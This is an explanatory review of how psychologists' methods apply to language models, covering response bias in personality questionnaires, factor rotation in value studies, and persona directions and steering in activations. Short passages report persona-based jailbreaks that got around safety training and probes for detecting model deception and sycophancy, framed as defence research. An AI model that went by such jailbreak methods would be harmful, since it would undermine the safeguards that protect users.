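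Answer scales also affected the names. In the first paper, the low end of the component stood for impulsive, reactive behaviour and the high end for inner experience. But some questionnaires number their answers from "strongly agree" upwards, so a higher number means less agreement. In the follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues found that these scales had put near-synonyms from different questionnaires at opposite ends of the second component. Recoding the answers so that higher always meant more agreement fixed this without changing any model's position.

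The same thing may have happened to the first component. Eleven of the 15 items most typical of its low end come from two questionnaires. One, on psychological well-being, uses a scale that starts at "strongly agree". The other, the BIS/BAS, is based on Gray's theory of reward and punishment, and its published scale runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the survey kept that numbering, the models that claimed the most inner experience also agreed more often that criticism hurts them and that they act on the spur of the moment. In that case, much of the contrast between experience and reactivity came from the answer scales.

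### Separating the trait from the bias

A model that favours the "agree" end of the scale will agree both that it worries and that it keeps calm. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff used such contradictions to measure response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. They gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait.

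They assume that a respondent's answer to an item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the respondent's bias and e is noise. The keying k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the respondent's mean answers to forward items (F) and reverse items (R) are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

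Subtracting one from the other gives the trait, and adding them gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

This calculation is a rotation. If each respondent is plotted as a point with coordinates F and R, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (F − R)/√2 and (F + R)/√2, which are the trait and the bias apart from a constant and a factor of √2. The same rotation changed warmth and assertiveness into engagement and bluntness in the circle of chatbot behaviours, where there was no reason to prefer either pair. Here the angle comes from the keying, which determines whether each statement counts towards neuroticism or against it. The keying was fixed before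 any model answered, so the axes don't depend on a rotation program or on the sample of models.

The angle depends on the assumptions that the trait shifts answers to forward and reverse items by equal amounts in opposite directions, and that the bias shifts them by equal amounts in the same direction. If the trait affected reverse items only half as much as forward ones, its line would lie about 27 degrees from the forward axis instead of 45. The keying also does not determine what the half-difference measures. Most people consider agreeableness desirable, so a model that gives socially desirable answers will get a high trait score for it. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts social desirability as part of the trait.

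Under the model, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A positive correlation therefore means that respondents differ more in bias, and a negative one that they differ more in the trait. These are the correlations that Meyer and colleagues found:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
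| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If ρ is the correlation, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variance, which is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

These figures also show that one can learn little about what a first component measures from its size. When two measures have equal variances, their first principal component lies at 45 degrees. For neuroticism, the first component of F and R would explain 84% of the variance in models, where it is the bias, and 91% in people, where it is the trait.

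Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Language models often mishandle negation, which could make them misread reverse-keyed items, but dropping the reverse items that contain negation barely changed the correlations. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias isn't simply a tendency to agree.

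Bias was only slightly smaller in larger open-weight models, and its relationship with size was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini available in spring 2026, showed less bias. Their median bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Forward and reverse items were still positively correlated among these models, but more weakly. Meyer and colleagues consider ten models too few for firm conclusions, so the evidence for bias is weakest for the models most people use.

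### Reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by whether its items correlate with one another once the reverse items have had their scores flipped. Bias can produce such correlations without any trait. Suppose that bias is the only thing the items share, so that the raw answers to any two items correlate at c. After scoring, a forward item and a reverse item correlate at −c. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed and there are many items, the average correlation is about

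c(1 − 2p)²

The average is c if all the items are forward and zero if half of them are reversed. A real trait would add a positive amount to every pair, so the average would stay above zero even if half the items were reversed.

Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 29 instruments, made up of the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. Some of the risk measures are choices between gambles, which can also be balanced by making the risky gamble option A in some problems and option B in others. A model that always picks B will then not look like a risk-taker.

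Among models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower average correlation between items (r = −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would take as evidence of a reliable scale. On balanced instruments, the average was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 for one behavioural task. Among people, the corresponding correlation was only −0.41, and answers to balanced instruments remained consistent. The pattern in models held under ten ways of asking the questions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95.

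The choice of items can therefore change a model's apparent personality. When Meyer and colleagues scored models on forward items alone and then on reverse items alone, the two profiles often didn't match. Averaged over the instruments, the bias that caused this mismatch was about 2.5 times as large in proprietary models as in the average person, and more than five times as large in open-weight models.

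These findings are about models in their default state, which Meyer and colleagues study because most users encounter models that way. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 personas, its answers to the BFI-2 were highly consistent even though half of the items are reverse-keyed, so a bias alone could not have produced them.

Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the models or the questionnaires. An item such as "I like to go to parties" assumes that the respondent has a body and a social life. A model whose trait score is at the midpoint may have no stable disposition, or may have one that these questions don't measure.

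### Did the two surveys find the same direction?

In the data from the 45 questionnaires, a model's score on A correlates at 0.89 with its tendency to agree with items regardless of content. Among the items that clearly mark A, agreeing raises the score on 226 and lowers it on only 14. With so few reversed items, a model that claims distress is hard to tell from one that agrees with nearly everything.

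But the tendency to agree cannot explain all of A. When answering as themselves, the 12 lowest-scoring models rated their agreement with distress items at 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When playing a typical person, they rated it at 0.41. A fixed preference for the "disagree" end would have kept both ratings low. The 12 highest-scoring models averaged 0.54 as themselves and 0.55 as a typical person. These answers near the middle could be claims of distress, or they could depend little on what the items say, so the two ends of the axis may need different explanations.

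The link with social desirability is also evidence that models aren't simply agreeing with every statement, since a model that did so should accept flattering and unflattering statements alike. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if nearly all models already agree with the flattering statements, an extra tendency to agree will show up mainly on the unflattering ones.

Plisiecki and colleagues tested the split between A and B by giving 206 open-weight models a questionnaire they wrote, with 24 items on A and 24 on B. The two scales correlated at 0.36, but the correlation fell to 0.03 after the researchers adjusted for how much each model agreed with both statements in two contradictory pairs, such as feeling anxious and feeling relaxed. Response bias therefore affects the angle between these axes as well as the models' scores. The adjustment uses only four items, and the unadjusted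 scores correlate at about 0.6 with the tendency to agree.

The best evidence for the rotated axes comes from Plisiecki and colleagues' comparison of 67 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, while A rose by only 0.04 and moved in different directions at different companies. Larger models tended to have lower A scores after post-training (a correlation of −0.42) but not before it (+0.11). These comparisons suggest that post-training moves models mostly along B. Like the drug studies in the dispute over Gray's axes, they provide evidence other than correlations between answers.

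Some of that movement may be response bias. After post-training, the models agreed more with every group of statements that counts towards A, by 0.09 to 0.20, and with the calm statements that count against it, by 0.22. A growing tendency to agree would produce both increases. Each scale has 20 forward items and four reverse ones, so a general rise of 0.15 in agreement would raise both scales by 0.10, which is half of the increase in B. The models also answered in different formats before and after post-training, because before post-training they cannot follow chat instructions.

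Both surveys' findings could hold for the models they tested. Meyer and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, while the 50 models in the first survey by Plisiecki and colleagues included many large commercial models, where response bias seems to be weaker.

To decide between the explanations, researchers could give one set of models statements on which the explanations predict different answers. The table shows how each tendency would change a model's agreement:

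| Statement | Tends to agree | Claims inner experience | Admits to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh feedback makes me feel hurt | More | More | More |
| I feel joy when a user succeeds | More | More | Less |
| I have no feelings of any kind | More | Less | No change |
| I often overlook errors in my own work | More | No change | More |
| I follow instructions accurately | More | No change | Less |

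A researcher could use several statements of each kind to estimate all three tendencies for every model and see which varies most across models. The wording sets the expected pattern in advance, as the keying does in the IPIP-NEO-300, so the analysis needs no rotation. The statements also make sense for a chatbot, unlike questions about parties.

Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier but untested method, which is to keep existing items and reverse the answer scale on half of them. This would distinguish a trait from a preference for high numbers, but not from a preference for the word "agree". Some scales in the 45 questionnaires already start at "strongly agree", which provides a rough version of this experiment. Near-synonyms aligned only after Plisiecki and colleagues recoded the answers as agreement, which suggests that models respond to the scale's labels and not just its numbers.

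## Have studies of model values found dimensions or chosen them?

Some researchers avoid questionnaires by letting models write freely and then rating the values the text expresses. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* and concluded that model values have five dimensions: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Their method copies the lexical studies behind the Big Five but uses language models in place of the dictionaries and human raters.

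### From model text to five factors

Ye and colleagues started with text that models had written in earlier studies of values and safety, plus a list of values that models had named when asked directly. One language model split the text into short statements, and another named the values behind each one. This gave 1,183 different values. Software then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent of any two that overlapped, which left 123.

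The 693 respondents were 33 models, each run with 21 prompts. Each respondent answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value. Another language model, ValueLlama, rated the answers on all 123 values.

One of the 21 prompts says only that the model is a helpful assistant. The other 20 each tell it to desire something, such as "having an exciting life" or "obeying all rules and laws". Nineteen of these come from Schwartz's refined list of 19 values, and the last is about animal welfare. Much of the variance in the data therefore lies along directions taken from Schwartz's theory. A model told to seek excitement will probably recommend more risks than the same model told to obey all laws, so a risk-taking factor may only show that models follow instructions.

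The rater could also be a source of factors. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, introduced ValueLlama and reported that its ratings of 17 models followed Schwartz's circle better than the models' questionnaire answers did. Its developers suggested that ValueLlama had learned which values go together and used this knowledge to produce coherent ratings. That helps when scoring a single text, but in a factor analysis, equity and equality may then correlate because the rater treats them as nearly the same, rather than because of how the 33 models behaved. This would affect the factor space itself as well as its axes.

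Ye and colleagues next ran a principal component analysis. The variances levelled off after the fifth or sixth component, and they kept five because these gave reliable factors. They also removed some values "to ensure clear loading patterns and desirable factor reliability". Their full table of loadings has 92 values, so 31 of the original 123 are missing from it. We would expect some values to load on several factors if the axes were at the wrong angle, or if no angle were right. Removing those values makes the rest look more like simple structure than the original list did.

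Ye and colleagues don't name a rotation in the main text or in the appendix on the principal component analysis. Without a rotation, the first factor is the direction of greatest variance, which depends on the word list, and 43 of the 92 values on that list belong to social responsibility. If they did rotate the factors, readers can't tell what rule placed the axes. Principal component scores are uncorrelated, and stay so after varimax, but risk-taking and rule-following correlate at −0.55. So they either used an oblique rotation or scored each factor by combining the values they had assigned to it.

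Researchers also choose the factors' names. The value "rule-following" loads only 0.445 on the factor of that name, the second-lowest loading among its 15 values. Realism, order, responsibility and prudence load between 0.68 and 0.71, so "prudence" would be a better name. The negative correlation with risk-taking would then be less surprising.

### Testing the five factors

Ye and colleagues compared their system with two versions of Schwartz's, one with his ten values and one with the four broader values that group them. They used confirmatory factor analysis and a test of how well the scores predict safety:

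| Value system | CFI | RMSEA | Accuracy of safety prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% ± 9 |
| Schwartz's four broad values | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% ± 16 |

The five factors have the best CFI but the worst RMSEA, and both are far from the usual thresholds of 0.95 and 0.06. The comparison also favoured the five factors, because Ye and colleagues had selected values partly because they loaded clearly on those factors, whereas they assigned the same values to Schwartz's categories by using software to match word meanings. They built the five factors on half of the data and tested them on the other half, but unless they kept all the rows from each model together, the same models appear in both halves.

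A low CFI is common with so many items, and Sühr and colleagues found one even for people. Still, this test had the best chance of supporting these axes. If each of the 92 values loads on only one of the five factors, the model fixes 368 loadings at zero, 348 of which the data could contradict. A good fit would have meant that hundreds of loadings are zero on these axes. The poor fit suggests that many values depend on more than one factor, even after the removals.

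The safety test cannot support the choice of axes. It uses 17 models and their scores on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. A linear classifier is trained on nine of the models to predict which of two is safer, four more are used to select the best version of the classifier, and the last four are used to test it. The classifier adds up a model's five scores with a weight on each, so if we rotate the axes, or remix the scores in any other invertible way, some set of weights will still rank the models identically. The accuracy of 87%, averaged over 30 random splits, is therefore evidence about the five-dimensional space and not about the five directions that Ye and colleagues named. In practice a remix might change the accuracy slightly, but only because the training software starts from particular weights and stops after a fixed number of steps.

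The weights themselves do depend on the axes. Ye and colleagues report a weight of 0.78 for rule-following and −0.74 for risk-taking, and conclude that rule-following makes models safer and risk-taking makes them less safe. If r and t are the two scores, then

0.78r − 0.74t = 0.76(r − t) + 0.02(r + t)

We could call r − t "caution". On these new axes, caution accounts for almost the whole effect, and r + t for very little.

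The result is weak evidence even about the space. Four test models form only six pairs, so a single error lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points. The earlier paper, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, reports 86% accuracy on the same task using six dimensions that Geert Hofstede devised for comparing national cultures, including masculinity and long-term orientation. Adding Schwartz's ten values to Hofstede's six dimensions reduced accuracy to 76%. Extra scores can't remove information, so with nine training models a system may do well partly because it has few dimensions. Ye and colleagues also rated the models' values from their answers to the benchmark's own prompts. A model that refuses to help a burglar will look both safe and law-abiding, which makes the prediction easier.

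Ye and colleagues also ran a test that could in principle distinguish one choice of axes from another. They trained a model to give answers that matched a target set of values, and measured the mismatch by adding up the absolute differences on each value. Like the lasso's penalty, this sum changes when the axes rotate. Training on the five factors gave a better harmlessness score than training on Schwartz's ten values (−1.26 against −1.40) and nearly the same helpfulness score (2.16 against 2.13). But Schwartz's values differ from the five factors in number and content as well as in their axes. Testing the axes alone would have required training on rotated versions of the five factors.

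They also report that the five factors form a circle, with rule-following opposite risk-taking. This is a lenient test, because the circular model estimates four angles and several other quantities from only the ten correlations among the factors. The circle may also come from the prompts, most of which describe values on Schwartz's circle. If the circle is real, it is a reason to doubt that the five axes are special, because values on a circle change gradually from one to the next, and other points on it would serve just as well as axes.

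The study's finding on consistency is better supported. Ye and colleagues measured 17 models with two sets of prompts, one designed to reveal values and the other to provoke harmful answers, and correlated each model's two profiles of scores. The correlations averaged 0.87, and only one, for an early version of Mistral 7B, was below 0.7. So a model mostly scores high and low on the same values when the prompts change.

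This consistency is in a model's profile, not in the loadings. It also doesn't show that the ratings can distinguish between models, since models with similar profiles would also correlate highly with one another. The ten Schwartz scores that the earlier paper reports for each model suggest that this problem is real. GPT-4 Turbo's profile correlates at 0.99 with that of Gemma 2B, a far smaller model from Google, and at 0.85 with that of a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters.

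### Three dimensions or five?

A year earlier, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, found three dimensions, which they called competence, character and integrity. Their method, ValueLex, asks models for words that describe their values. They used more than 30 models and varied sampling settings, such as temperature, to get 525 respondents. The models produced 43,884 words, 197 of them distinct. Biedma and colleagues factor-analysed which words occurred together, then grouped words with similar meanings and had GPT-4 name the groups.

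Factor analysis groups words that the same respondents use, but the grouping by meaning could put "kindness" with "empathy" even if no model ever gave both. The three dimensions are therefore categories of words and need not be directions in which models differ. The number of dimensions also depended on the models tested. When Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure with models that had not been fine-tuned, they collected 564 different words and found four dimensions, which resembled Schwartz's four broad values.

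Ye and colleagues argue that ValueLex's direct questions miss some values, that changing the sampling settings does little to make respondents more diverse, and that words can occur together without reflecting related values. To support the last point, they matched ValueLex's words to Schwartz's values and found that the pattern of co-occurrence mostly contradicted his circle. But they also argue that models need their own value system, in which case a departure from the human circle is not by itself a sign of error.

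The five factors could in theory be a finer division of the three dimensions. Ye and colleagues included ValueLex's words among their sources, so we can check where some of them ended up:

| Value | ValueLex dimension | Factor in Ye and colleagues | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Character | Social responsibility | 0.89 |
| Unbiased | Integrity | Social responsibility | 0.78 |
| Transparency | Integrity | Social responsibility | 0.71 |
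| Knowledge | Competence | Social responsibility | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | Competence | Social responsibility | 0.49 |
| Efficiency | Competence | Rule-following | 0.67 |
| Reliability | Competence | Rule-following | 0.60 |

Social responsibility includes words from all three of ValueLex's dimensions, so the five factors are not subdivisions of those dimensions. The words for competence are split between two factors.

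The two systems might still describe overlapping spaces using different axes. To find out, researchers could score the same models on both systems and see how well each set of scores predicts the other. A similar comparison is already possible between ValueLex and Schwartz. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online platform that scores 33 models on both, along with moral foundations and safety. Users select a system, and by default the platform ranks models by their average score on it. Even if two systems covered exactly the same space, these averages could rank the models differently, because each average gives equal weight to its own system's axes.

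For now, the simplest explanation for the different numbers of dimensions is that the studies used different words, respondents and ways of grouping words. For example, an assistant asked to list its values is more likely to name "accuracy" than "adventure", so ValueLex had little chance of finding a risk-taking dimension. Ye and colleagues had a much better chance because they told some of their respondents to want an exciting life.

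### Scoring models on Schwartz's values

Some of the five factors look like Schwartz's values under other names. Risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with security and at 0.60 with self-direction, so it lies close to his axis from conservation to openness to change. Rationality correlates below 0.5 with every one of the ten values, which Ye and colleagues interpret as a difference between models and people. These low correlations don't establish that rationality lies outside Schwartz's space, because an equal blend of five uncorrelated values would correlate at only 0.45 with each of them, even though the five together determined it completely. Ye and colleagues would need to test how well all ten values together predict rationality.

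Researchers who simply score models on Schwartz's values don't have to choose a rotation after seeing the data, and they can compare their results with one another's and decades of results from people. Schwartz's theory also makes a testable prediction about the order of the values around a circle. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, models' questionnaire answers contradicted that prediction, even after the researchers subtracted each model's average answer to reduce response bias.

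Studies that score models on dimensions taken from research on people cannot find a dimension on which models differ but people don't. Ye and colleagues found that Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of 512 sampled conversations between people and models, while their own longer list covered all of them. A value's name may also mean something different when applied to a model. A person who scores high on hedonism wants pleasure, but a chatbot with a high score may only be advising users to enjoy themselves.

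*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to use Schwartz's values this way. It placed 106 models, each tested with 150,000 queries, in the same ten-dimensional space as about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models clustered in a small region at or beyond the edge of the human population, and most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Rotating the axes would not change these distances, so this result doesn't depend on Schwartz's ten values being the right directions to name, although the study's lists of each model's three top-ranked values do.

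The cause of the gap is less clear. About 92% of the squared distance comes from a difference in averages, but a model's average would also shift if the model tended to favour one end of the answer scale. Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models had less varied values than the population of any country, but they compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people.

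In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models and 35 people sort the same 140 statements, based on Schwartz's refined values, into nine levels of priority. Each level had to hold a set number of statements, the same for every respondent, so none could favour the top of the scale. Zheng and colleagues applied varimax to the human data and named three viewpoints, but their comparison with the models doesn't depend on that rotation. They gave each statement coordinates on the three human factors, rotated this map to match each model's map as closely as possible, and then correlated the two. They also compared the distances between statements, which rotation doesn't change.

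The human and model maps matched only weakly. After the best rotation, the highest correlation between them was 0.37, which both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 reached. Because the rotation is chosen to make the maps agree, even two unrelated maps of this size would score roughly 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below that. The distances between statements correlated at 0.18 at most.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the human map describes differences between people, while each model's map describes differences between ten runs of that model. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same order every time, so they would have had no map to compare even if that order had matched a person's perfectly. GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem, as its runs correlated at only 0.47 on average at a temperature of 0. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt, its average rankings under the different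 wordings correlated at just 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at 0.7. Because GPT-5.1's rankings depended so much on wording, no choice of axes could give a stable description of its priorities.

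## Are personality directions inside a model better determined than questionnaire factors?

When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can record the numbers the model computes as it writes, and several groups have looked for personality in them. Researchers can read this internal state exactly, which removes one uncertainty of factor analysis, where a respondent's position on a factor is unobserved and partly undetermined. They still have to decide which directions in the internal state to name.

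### How to compute a persona direction

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes each one through a series of layers. After each layer, the model's state for that token is a long list of numbers called an activation (8,192 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an activation as a point in a high-dimensional space. Some directions in this space correspond to meaningful features, and the point's position along one of these directions reflects how strongly that feature is present.

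To find a direction for warmth, a researcher tells the model to be warm, has it answer a set of questions, and averages the activations over all the tokens of its answers. The researcher then repeats this with an instruction to be cold, and subtracts:

v = (average under "be warm") − (average under "be cold")

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 2) and (1, 1), the direction v would be their difference, (2, 1). The researcher can measure warmth by calculating how far along v a new activation lies, or steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes.

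Two averages determine a single line, so the researcher has no rotation to choose. But the researcher chose warmth as the trait to measure before starting, and instructions to be engaged or disengaged would have produced a different line in the same way.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to map the space without first choosing a few traits. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each character, a model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged each character's middle-layer activations over the answers that were. Some characters contributed two averages, one for answers fully in character and one for answers in which the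 model still identified as an AI.

This gave between 377 and 463 averages per model, so the respondents are characters played by one model, not different models. Lu and colleagues subtracted the overall mean and computed principal components.

Four components account for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to ones like an evaluator or a consultant. The models' default assistant persona lies almost at the evaluator end of this component, but nearer the middle of the others.

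Activations in different models have no common coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared components through the characters. They measured how closely each character's average aligned with a component, then correlated these values between models. They also repeated the whole procedure with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", in place of the characters:

| Component | Characters: Qwen and Llama | Characters: Gemma and the others | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma and the others |
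|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.81 | Above 0.81 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 | 0.86 | Above 0.70 |
| Third | 0.56 | Near 0 | 0.91 | Above 0.72 |

The first component is impressively consistent across models, given the same characters and questions. The later ones are less so, at least for characters.

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a different direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average across all the characters it fully played. Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities. For example, when told to act as an economist, Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. Steering further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

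Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks assigned the model harmful personas and, without steering, worked between 65% and 89% of the time. Lu and colleagues also tested "capping", which prevents activations from falling below a typical value on the axis. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

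They recommend the contrast with the default assistant because the first component can differ from it. At the middle layer, the cosine between the two was above 0.71 in every model, so they could be up to 45 degrees apart. That is still strong alignment, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But a 45-degree rotation also changed warmth and assertiveness into engagement and bluntness. Steering along the first component had similar effects, although capping along it was worse at preventing harmful answers. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest.

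### Why principal components only seem to fix the axes

The axes of principal components depend on which characters are sampled, so computing them with a formula does not make them a property of the model.

Suppose that fantastical characters lie a distance d from ordinary ones along one direction, that collective characters, such as a swarm, lie the same distance from individuals along another, and that the two distinctions are unrelated. If a share p of the characters on the list falls on one side of a distinction, the variance along that direction is p(1 − p)d². With half the list fantastical and a tenth collective, the variances are 0.25d² and 0.09d², so the first component separates fantastical characters from ordinary ones. Swapping the proportions would make it separate collective characters from individuals without any change to the model.

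*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) applied much the same method to shorter lists of characters in two small Llama models. With eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower) and a default assistant, the first component separated deception from honesty. With five flatterers and enablers, five critics and sceptics, and a default assistant, the first component separated sycophancy from criticism. The paper does not settle whether the clusters of behaviour it found reflect distinct states of the model or the way the axes were built.

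Mahadik and Skapars also trained classifiers to detect deception and sycophancy. In most cases, classifiers that used only the first three components transferred to new data sets better than classifiers that used the raw activations. This supports the three-dimensional space but not the choice of axes within it, because the classifiers penalise the sum of squared weights, which rotation doesn't change.

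The results of the Assistant Axis study show the same dependence on the list. The second component in Qwen and Llama separated collective characters from individual ones when Lu and colleagues used characters, but analytical traits from intuitive ones when they used traits.

Rescaling the activations also moves the components. If two of the numbers in an activation have variances of 4 and 1 and correlate at 0.5, the first component lies 17 degrees from the first number's axis. Dividing each number by its standard deviation moves the component to 45 degrees. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not rescale the individual numbers, whereas some studies of Big Five directions do.

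Finally, components are unstable when their variances are close. If two directions have variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the principal components lie at an angle θ to them, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (v₁ − v₂)

With variances of 2.0 and 1.9, a covariance of 0.1 turns the axes by about 32 degrees, but with variances of 10 and 2, it turns them by less than 1 degree. In the first case, two unrelated directions measured on 400 independently sampled characters would typically have a covariance of about √(2.0 × 1.9/400), or 0.1, by chance.

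This may explain why the first component agreed across models better than the later ones did. In Llama, 19 components share 70% of the variance, so many neighbouring components must have similar variances. Lu and colleagues also compared Gemma before and after post-training, using the same text for both versions. Each character's average activation was almost identical in the two versions, with cosines above 0.99. The first three components had cosines of only 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, which correspond to angles of 22, 30 and 34 degrees. (The averages may look more alike than they are if every character shares a large common part, which subtracting the mean removes.)

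Some uses of this research do not depend on the choice of axes. Beckmann and Butlin argue from persona vectors and related findings that, if language models have minds, those minds might be personas. Their argument seems to require that personas be coherent and repeatable. That depends on where personas lie in the space, which rotating the axes does not change.

### What steering shows

Steering can show that a direction has a causal effect, which correlations cannot, for example when adding the direction to a model's activations makes its replies warmer. But it is weaker evidence for a particular set of axes than the drug experiments that gave psychologists a reason to take Gray's axes seriously. Nobody could choose which mixture of behaviours an anti-anxiety drug would change, whereas researchers choose the direction of a steering vector.

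When the changes are small, combining two steering vectors roughly combines their effects. If v₁ makes a chatbot warmer and v₂ makes it more assertive, then (v₁ + v₂)/√2 makes it more engaged and (v₂ − v₁)/√2 makes it blunter. All four vectors steer the chatbot, so successful steering with one pair is no reason to prefer it to the other.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, computed directions for the Big Five in 14 models by subtracting averages. In 11 of the models, these directions controlled the traits in open-ended answers better than an established prompting method did. The same technique also worked for other psychological scales. In one demonstration, switching directions partway through an essay about *Finding Nemo* made it express conformity to feminine norms, then sadism, then conformity to masculine norms. Steering along one Big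 Five direction tended to shift the other traits, even though each direction was built for a single trait.

A researcher who measures only the intended trait will miss changes in the others. For example, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, a 2026 paper on steering through a model's internal features, tuned each Big Five trait in isolation and left measuring the effects on the other four for future work. Without those measurements, a direction that raises extraversion alone looks the same as one that raises both extraversion and agreeableness.

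The size of a steering effect is not a good guide either, because a weak effect can mean that a trait is well established rather than missing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested directions for 53 traits in two models. In one of them, steering raised the score for "hyperbolic" by 42 points and for "impolite" by 41, but slightly lowered the scores for "respectful" and "dependable". The model was respectful and dependable by default, so there was little room to increase either score.

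Separately from rotation, different vectors can have the same effect. If adding a vector n to an activation doesn't change the model's output, then the steering vectors v and v + n have identical effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this using a linear approximation and test it in two models on five traits, including agreeableness. They added random perpendicular directions to each steering vector and compared the replies. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

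They also computed each steering vector in two ways, as a difference of averages and as a first principal component. For agreeableness in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.33), yet the replies differed by only 0.07 standard deviations.

These small differences are informative only if both vectors changed the replies substantially, since two vectors that do almost nothing will also look equivalent. We would also expect a random direction in thousands of dimensions to have little effect on any particular trait. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the algebra, which holds whenever part of the activation has no effect on the output. If a vector steers the model successfully, some part of it affects the replies, but the whole vector may not be the model's representation of agreeableness.

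### Did the Big Five come out of the activations?

Several groups have reported Big Five directions inside language models, but in most of these studies the researchers supplied the five traits. The directions would support the Big Five if an analysis of the activations had found them without being given the traits.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They gave the self-descriptions back to the model, recorded its activations on ten unrelated questions, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The directions also separated adjectives with high loadings on each trait from those with low loadings, so they captured something more general than the questionnaire. Steering with them worked well when the model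 had to choose between statements but had limited influence on open-ended writing.

They also looked for directions without using the trait scores, by finding where the activations varied most. At the end of the prompt, these directions were nearly perpendicular to the Big Five directions. They also tended to be the same across traits. So a regression could find the Big Five in the activations, but they were not the main ways in which the activations varied.

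Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a direction for each of five traits by taking the difference between the average activations for text labelled high and low on that trait. In four models, the first three principal components of the five directions accounted for 93% to 96% of their variance, and the team concluded that the traits share a low-dimensional space. But three components would account for 75% even if the directions were perpendicular and equal in length, because subtracting their mean leaves only four dimensions. The directions therefore do overlap, but less than the percentages suggest.

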